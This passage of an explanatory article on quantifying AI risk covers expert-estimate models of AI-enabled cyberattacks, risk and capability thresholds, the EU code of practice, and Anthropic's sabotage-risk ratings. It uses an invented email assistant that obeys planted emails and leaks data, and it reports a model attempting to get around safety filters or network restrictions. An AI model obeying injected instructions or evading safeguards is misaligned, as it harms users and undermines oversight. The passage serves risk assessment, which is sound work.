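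The $103 million is almost the same as the $102 million without AI, but the two can't be compared directly to measure AI's effect, because one is the peak of a very lopsided distribution and the other is a product of best estimates. Murray and colleagues therefore compare the mean damage with and without AI. With the AI of October 2025, the mean rose in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all for the amateur invoice fraud. It rose further for AI that solves every benchmark task. None of the four factors was the main cause across all scenarios.

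The top of the range for total damage is about 200 times the bottom, while moving from one level of AI to the other roughly doubles the most likely value. The comparison between the two levels may still be more reliable than the estimate for either one, because a mistake in, say, the number of criminal groups without AI would affect both estimates in the same direction. The researchers similarly advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think the models can help set priorities.

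### Where simulated and human experts disagreed

In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the damage. This was partly because the simulated experts thought the AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But these experts also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those set for the world without AI, which alone lowers the mean. For example, a lognormal factor with a range of 5% to 50% has a median of 16% and a mean of 20%. If a second estimator gives the same median but is almost certain of it, the mean drops to 16%. Four such factors multiplied together would reduce the estimated damage by 62%, even if nobody thought AI had made attackers less capable.

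The simulated experts can be compared with human ones only in the small-company ransomware scenario. Their probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the estimates are multiplied together, so if the simulated experts put three quantities at half the human figures, their total would be one eighth of the human total. The two groups' estimates of the total increase in risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

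The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did, perhaps because all five were the same model. The simulated experts sometimes estimated a lower risk for a model that could solve a harder task, although they had been told that it could also solve all the easier ones. The human experts made mistakes too. One estimated a factor with AI help at a third of its value without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the value without AI.

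We can't tell which group was closer to the truth, because nobody knows the true figures. If the human experts were right, the results for the other eight scenarios are probably too low, a possibility Murray and colleagues acknowledge. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which shares an author with the SaferAI study, argues for simulated experts because language models have learned from research papers and threat reports, can produce thousands of estimates cheaply, and can repeat the exercise whenever the threat changes. These are good reasons to use them to explore a risk model, for instance to find which factor matters most, but repeated estimates from the same language model are not independent opinions.

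### Newer risk models

The study's "current" AI is now a year old, and newer models are considerably better at hacking, as AISI's tests on simulated networks showed. The column for AI that solves every benchmark task may now be more relevant.

Other groups have since built similar models. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, published *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, by John Halstead and Luca Righetti, in July 2026. The report covers programs that spread between computers by themselves and damage data. GovAI asked experts what would happen if AI that helps build such worms became widely available. In that scenario, their median probability of at least one attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. GovAI warns that the sample was small and the evidence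 fragmentary. The result does not confirm SaferAI's numbers, because the scenario is different.

### Is a product of guesses better than one guess?

Breaking a question into steps helps only if people can estimate the steps much better than the whole. Suppose an expert who guesses the number of leaks directly is usually right to within a factor of 10. If the expert instead estimates four factors, each to within a factor of 3, and the errors are independent, the product is usually right to within a factor of 3^√4 = 9, which is barely better than the direct guess. If each factor is right only to within a factor of 4, the product is right to within a factor of 16, which is worse. If the errors all go in the same direction, even estimates that are each within a factor of 3 can give a product that is off by a factor of 81.

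In the email example, the calculation is right to within a factor of about 7 either way, while the range from the incident record extends by a factor of about 4, so the three recorded leaks are more informative about this harm than the calculation. The calculation is more useful for harms with no record, or for predicting what would happen if the company improved the filter.

One commenter raised this objection in a 2026 online discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post by SaferAI researchers. The commenter suspected that asking experts about the final outcome would work better than modelling each step. The researchers replied that experts already interpret narrow questions differently and might imagine quite different scenarios when asked a broad one. Both views are plausible, and neither side pointed to a direct test. One possible test would be to ask a random half of the experts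 about the outcome and the other half about the steps, then compare their answers with what happens. This would require a harm common enough to count within a year or two.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's epidemic study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the experts estimated the outcome directly. This was much less work for them, but when two experts disagree, their answers do not show whether they differ about the number of attackers, the attackers' skill or the spread of the disease.

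The best argument for estimating each step separately is that other people can check and replace individual estimates. If the company tests its filter on the right messages and finds a miss rate of 40%, it can replace the experts' 20% with that figure and keep the other estimates. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, add that events can prove a number wrong, but not a phrase like "significant risk". If a model predicts ten times as much damage and losses stay flat, its developers have to explain why. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was useful in this way. America's nuclear regulator partly rejected its findings four years later, but *Quantitative AI risk assessment* argues that the study's explicit assumptions gave reviewers something specific to criticise.

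There are also several arguments against it:

- **False precision.** A result such as $103 million looks like a measurement, and people may quote it without the range.
- **Missing scenarios.** The cyber study covers nine kinds of attack, and its authors make no claim to know the total risk. Its method also cannot represent attacks that only AI makes possible, because there is no earlier rate to start from.
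- **Weak indicators.** Neither benchmark tests persuasion, so the cyber study uses Cybench's cryptography puzzles to estimate how well criminals will negotiate a ransom. The experts disagreed about this step more than most.
- **Omitted responses.** The model does not include defenders who improve their own security with AI, which makes the estimates too high. It also assumes that attackers can get past every safeguard on the AI model itself.

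The SaferAI researchers concede in the same discussion that they treat all the factors as independent. Statistical tools called copulas could link the factors, but experts would then have to estimate the strength of every link. The models do contain some dependence, because experts estimate each step's chance of success assuming that the previous step worked. Each run of the simulation also takes all its values from one expert, so it can reflect that expert's pessimism about several factors at once. Neither feature accounts for criminals who launch more attacks because earlier ones were profitable.

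### When the calculation itself is wrong

Every range so far assumes that the company has drawn the right diagram. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) how to allow for the possibility that it has not. If X is the harm and A means that the argument behind the estimate is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A calculation may put the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, but the chance that a complicated calculation contains a serious mistake is much higher. "Probing the Improbable" applies this point to arguments that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, could not destroy the Earth.

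For common harms, the correction makes little difference. Suppose the company is 95% confident in its calculation for ordinary leaks, and would put the chance of at least one leak at 30% if the calculation were worthless. The overall probability then falls from 73% to about 71%.

For rare harms, it can decide the answer. Suppose the company calculates a one-in-a-million chance that the assistant will forward a customer's entire mailbox next year. It is again 95% confident in the calculation, and would otherwise put the chance at 1%. The total is

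0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000.

Almost all of the 1 in 2,000 estimate comes from the second term. Lowering the calculated figure from one in a million to one in a billion would barely change it, while becoming more confident in the calculation would lower it a great deal. Both the 5% and the 1% are guesses, so the estimate is no more reliable than they are. It still shows that the company cannot honestly claim a risk of one in a million.

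A second calculation by an outside team could support a lower figure. If each calculation has an independent 5% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is 0.25%, and the total falls to about 1 in 40,000. But two teams that start from the same diagram will leave out the same scenarios, so the outside team should draw its own diagram before it sees the company's.

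## Judging whether an estimate can support a decision

The simulation for the invented email assistant gave a mean of 3.2 leaks a year, with a 90% range from 0.24 to 11. The top of that range is about 46 times the bottom, and whether the range is too wide depends on what the company has to decide.

### Ranking, comparing with a limit, testing further

Suppose the company can afford only one of two equally priced improvements. A better filter would halve the share of messages that get through by mistake. Hiding account numbers from the assistant would cut the share of messages that contain private data by a quarter. The better filter would leave 0.12 to 5.5 leaks a year, and hiding the account numbers would leave 0.18 to 8.3. The filter is the better choice even though the two ranges overlap almost completely, because the number of planted emails is uncertain but affects both options equally.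 Whatever that number is, the filter leaves two thirds as many leaks.

Suppose the company's insurer will not cover an assistant that leaks more than twice a year on average. The same range doesn't show whether the assistant meets this limit. The median of 1.6 is below it, the mean of 3.2 is above it, and the simulation gives a 43% chance that the true rate is too high. If the limit were 20 leaks a year, the chance of exceeding it would be under 2%, and the company wouldn't need to refine the estimate.

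The company could also use the estimate to decide whether to test more, for example by running further tests whenever the chance of exceeding the limit is above 10%. The estimate of 43% is well above that, and if it is wrong, the company will only have run an unneeded test. The company should then test whatever could change the answer. If a test put the filter's miss rate at 5%, the low end of the experts' range, the chance of exceeding two leaks a year would fall to about 7%. At 50%, the high end, it would rise to about 85%. Measuring the share of messages with private data would be less useful, because any result within the current range would leave the chance between 31% and 56%.

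### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

The insurer's limit is a *risk threshold*, a limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example from the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many industries use two limits like this. When a risk falls between the two, the operator has to keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

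A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer has to add safeguards, whatever the estimated harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes one of the company's thresholds as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them.

The main argument for risk thresholds is that they limit the harm itself. A dangerous ability may cause little harm if attackers can't get access to the model, and a modest one may cause a lot if millions of people use the model. Risk thresholds can also use the same unit for cyberattacks and biological weapons, which helps a company spend its safety budget consistently. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to see the estimate and then decide that the risk was acceptable all along.

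The main objection to setting a limit on estimated risk is that estimates of AI risk are unreliable, and a limit gives companies a reason to produce low ones. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different steps leading to harm, so that no assessor can push the overall estimate towards a preferred result.

It is also hard to agree on a limit. The acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. The limit has to match the number of scenarios it covers. American regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards of a rocket launch, but later set a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. If an AI company applied the same limit to each scenario separately, it could meet the limit by splitting a large risk into ten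 small ones.

Companies mostly use capability thresholds because they can test a model's abilities themselves before release, but not how many criminals want to misuse it. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, but use risk thresholds to help set them. Crossing a risk threshold could still lead to steps such as notifying the board or running extra tests.

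The invented company can work backwards in this way from the limit of two leaks a year to a limit on a test result:

2 / (2,400 × 0.20 × 0.30) = 1.4%

If the assistant obeys more than 1.4% of the planted emails in a test, the company has to add safeguards. The old version, at 2.25%, would fail. This rule is easy to apply, but it can become outdated even if the assistant doesn't change. If attackers plant ten times as many emails, the limit should fall to 0.14%, and the company can't learn this from the test.

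### What the EU code requires

The European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a *Safety & Security Chapter* for the most advanced models. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk. The estimate may be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative", and signatories may express it as a probability distribution, a matrix or a score, with "moderate" given as one example.

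To decide whether a risk is acceptable, signatories set measurable tiers based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. Including risk estimates in a tier's definition is optional. The code therefore roughly follows Koessler and colleagues' recommendation to use capabilities as the main trigger. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, has proposed adding a second trigger based on safety benchmarks.

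Signatories must also leave a safety margin that takes into account how accurate similar assessments have been. If the invented company's earlier estimates were typically too low by a factor of three, it could divide its 1.4% limit by three and act when its estimate reaches about 0.5%. A company can't calculate this adjustment if it has never checked its earlier estimates.

The reporting duties are stricter than the rules on format. Before release, a signatory must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies why the risks are acceptable and states what conditions would invalidate that justification. The report must also compare the risk with and without safeguards and include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test. These requirements would help a regulator identify a weak estimate, even if the estimate were only a single word. The public may see much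 less, because companies only have to publish summaries, and only where necessary.

One of the required estimates can be checked against a clear outcome fairly soon. Signatories must forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far, and may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. The AI Office could keep these forecasts and compare them with what happens.

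### What companies' frameworks contain

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion on a seven-level scale from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment), then combined the scores using weights they chose themselves. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing policy on every criterion would score 54%.

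For risk modelling, Meta scored 41% and xAI 31%, while the other ten companies scored between 4% and 29%. Meta's framework describes concrete attack scenarios, and xAI's framework lists five steps toward a biological or chemical weapon. None of the twelve frameworks gives a probability or severity score for its risk models.

The companies' statements about how much risk they will accept have the same gap. xAI names a level of harm, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, but doesn't set a maximum probability for it. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and also doesn't say what probability would be too high. Even with a perfect estimate of the risk, an outsider could not use either statement to decide whether the company should release its model.

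OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks also had clauses that let the companies take competitors' safeguards into account. Koessler and colleagues had warned that if companies measure their own risk against what they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

The scores measure what companies promise in their policies, which may differ from what they do. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without the test report it had promised in its own framework. They put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, at 21% and 20%, while another assessment, which included research and test reports, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Two researchers made the first scores and two more reviewed them until few disagreements remained, so the results don't show how far independent raters would have differed. The researchers work at SaferAI, which helped the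 company G42 write the framework that came third. They publish their reasons for all 780 individual scores, so anyone who disagrees can recalculate the totals.

The assessment covers Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company has since replaced. Under the February 2026 version, Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports that cover all its models together. In the first report, Anthropic set out to evaluate how much catastrophic risk its systems pose, given their abilities and the company's safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has sections on what these reports should contain, what the company may redact and how outside experts review them.

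### What an outsider can check in "very low"

Anthropic describes in words how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called this risk "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models of summer 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic used almost the same words for Claude Opus 4.6. It later called the risk from Claude Mythos Preview very low but higher than for earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also called the risk "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic rated the risk from Claude Opus 5 "very low" on 24 July 2026. Three weeks later, the second Risk Report raised the rating to "low" (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

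If the risk can rise from one model to the next and still be "very low", the label covers a range of probabilities. Readers can't tell how wide that range is or how close a model is to the top of it. They also can't tell from the label why the rating changed in August. The risk may have grown, Anthropic may have learned more about it, or a report on all models may have needed a higher rating than a report on one.

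Words such as "very low" also can't be compared with a limit. If "very low" means a chance of 1 in 1,000 per year, it is ten times the level that British nuclear regulators consider unacceptable for the death of one member of the public. If it means 1 in 10 million, it is well inside the range they consider broadly acceptable. A company whose evidence doesn't support a precise number has a fair reason not to give a single figure, but it can still give a range. A range of "between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100" would show readers how uncertain the estimate is, and that it can't settle whether the risk is below 1 in 10,000.

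Outsiders can check some of the evidence behind the ratings. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the internal completions it monitored. Readers can ask how many completions Anthropic monitored and how many attempts the monitoring would have missed. At just under 0.01%, a million completions would include almost 100 attempts. But the figure covers only minor misbehaviour, and no published calculation shows how to get from it to a rating of "very low".

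Independent reviewers can look further. METR's review of the 2025 pilot report came out alongside the report. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic redacted parts of the public report and gave the full version to an internal team whose job is to challenge the report. Public readers have to trust that the redacted passages support the conclusion.

A rating also depends on safeguards working as described. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier and revised its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons. An estimate that assumed the classifier worked throughout would have been too low for those eleven months.

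### Scoring and updating after release

Once a system is in use, a company can compare its forecasts with what happens, as OpenAI did with its replayed conversations. A good method for scoring these forecasts doesn't reward understatement. Suppose a company believes there is a 10% chance of a leak next month, and a regulator scores it by the distance between its stated probability and the outcome (1 for a leak, 0 for none), with lower scores being better. The company can expect a score of 0.18 if it states 10% and 0.10 if it states zero, so it gets its best expected score by claiming there is no risk.

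The Brier score squares the distance between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. If the company believes the probability is 10%, its expected score is 0.09 for stating 10% and 0.10 for stating zero, so it does best by stating its real belief. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*. For very small probabilities, the Brier score hardly penalises a false zero. The logarithmic score is better for these, because a forecaster who states zero gets an infinitely bad score if the event happens.

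A regulator can check ranges too. If a company's 90% ranges are accurate, about two of every 20 outcomes should fall outside them. There is only about a 1% chance that six or more of the 20 would, so seeing that many would be good evidence that the ranges are too narrow.

The company should also update the estimate itself. Suppose it releases the retrained assistant and cautiously starts from the old version's mean of 3.2 leaks a year. To keep the calculation simple, it spreads its belief over possible leak rates λ with an *exponential distribution*, in which higher rates are steadily less plausible:

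belief in λ before release ∝ e^(−λ/3.2)

(The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to".) If leaks are independent, the chance of none in t years is e^(−λt). By Bayes' theorem, the company multiplies the two, which gives another exponential distribution with a mean of

1 / (1/3.2 + t)

After three months without a leak, t is 0.25 and the new mean is 1 / (0.3125 + 0.25), or about 1.8 leaks a year. One leak in that time would double the mean to about 3.6. The lognormal distribution from the simulation would give about 1.5 for the same three months without a leak, so the shape of the starting belief matters somewhat. The result also depends on how many leaks the company notices. If it notices only half, three months with no leak noticed count as six weeks, and the mean falls only to 2.3.

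A quiet period is much weaker evidence about rare harms. If the company starts from a mean of one forwarded mailbox in 2,000 years, a year without one lowers the estimate only to one in 2,001 years. thezvi argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the absence of an AI catastrophe so far does little to offset the growing danger from more capable models. Updating also assumes that the system and its attackers stay the same. Signatories of the EU code have to revise their reports if a model gains new tools, if people start using it differently, or if a serious incident or near miss involves it or a similar model. They normally have to revise the reports for their most capable models at least every six months.

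### Questions to ask about an estimate

- **Can you turn it into an expected number of harms?** If two careful readers get different numbers, the estimate lacks a clear harm event, exposure or period.
- **Where is the limit within the range?** If the limit falls inside the range and the company compares it only with the midpoint, the estimate doesn't support the decision.
- **Did the company set the limit first?** A limit that first appears alongside the estimate, or that moved after a bad result, may have been chosen to fit.
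- **Which safeguards does it assume, and who checks that they work?** A filter that was off for months without anyone noticing makes the estimate wrong for that whole time.
- **Which single input could reverse the decision?** If that input is a guess and the company could have tested it, the estimate isn't finished.
- **Could the tests have found the fault?** If the company never ran them on a positive control, a clean result is weak evidence.
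- **How accurate were the company's earlier estimates?** If it can't produce any, or if many outcomes fell outside its 90% ranges, the new range is probably too narrow.
- **What would make the company change the figure?** If the same number or label survives a new model, new tools or a serious incident without a fresh calculation, nobody is updating it.
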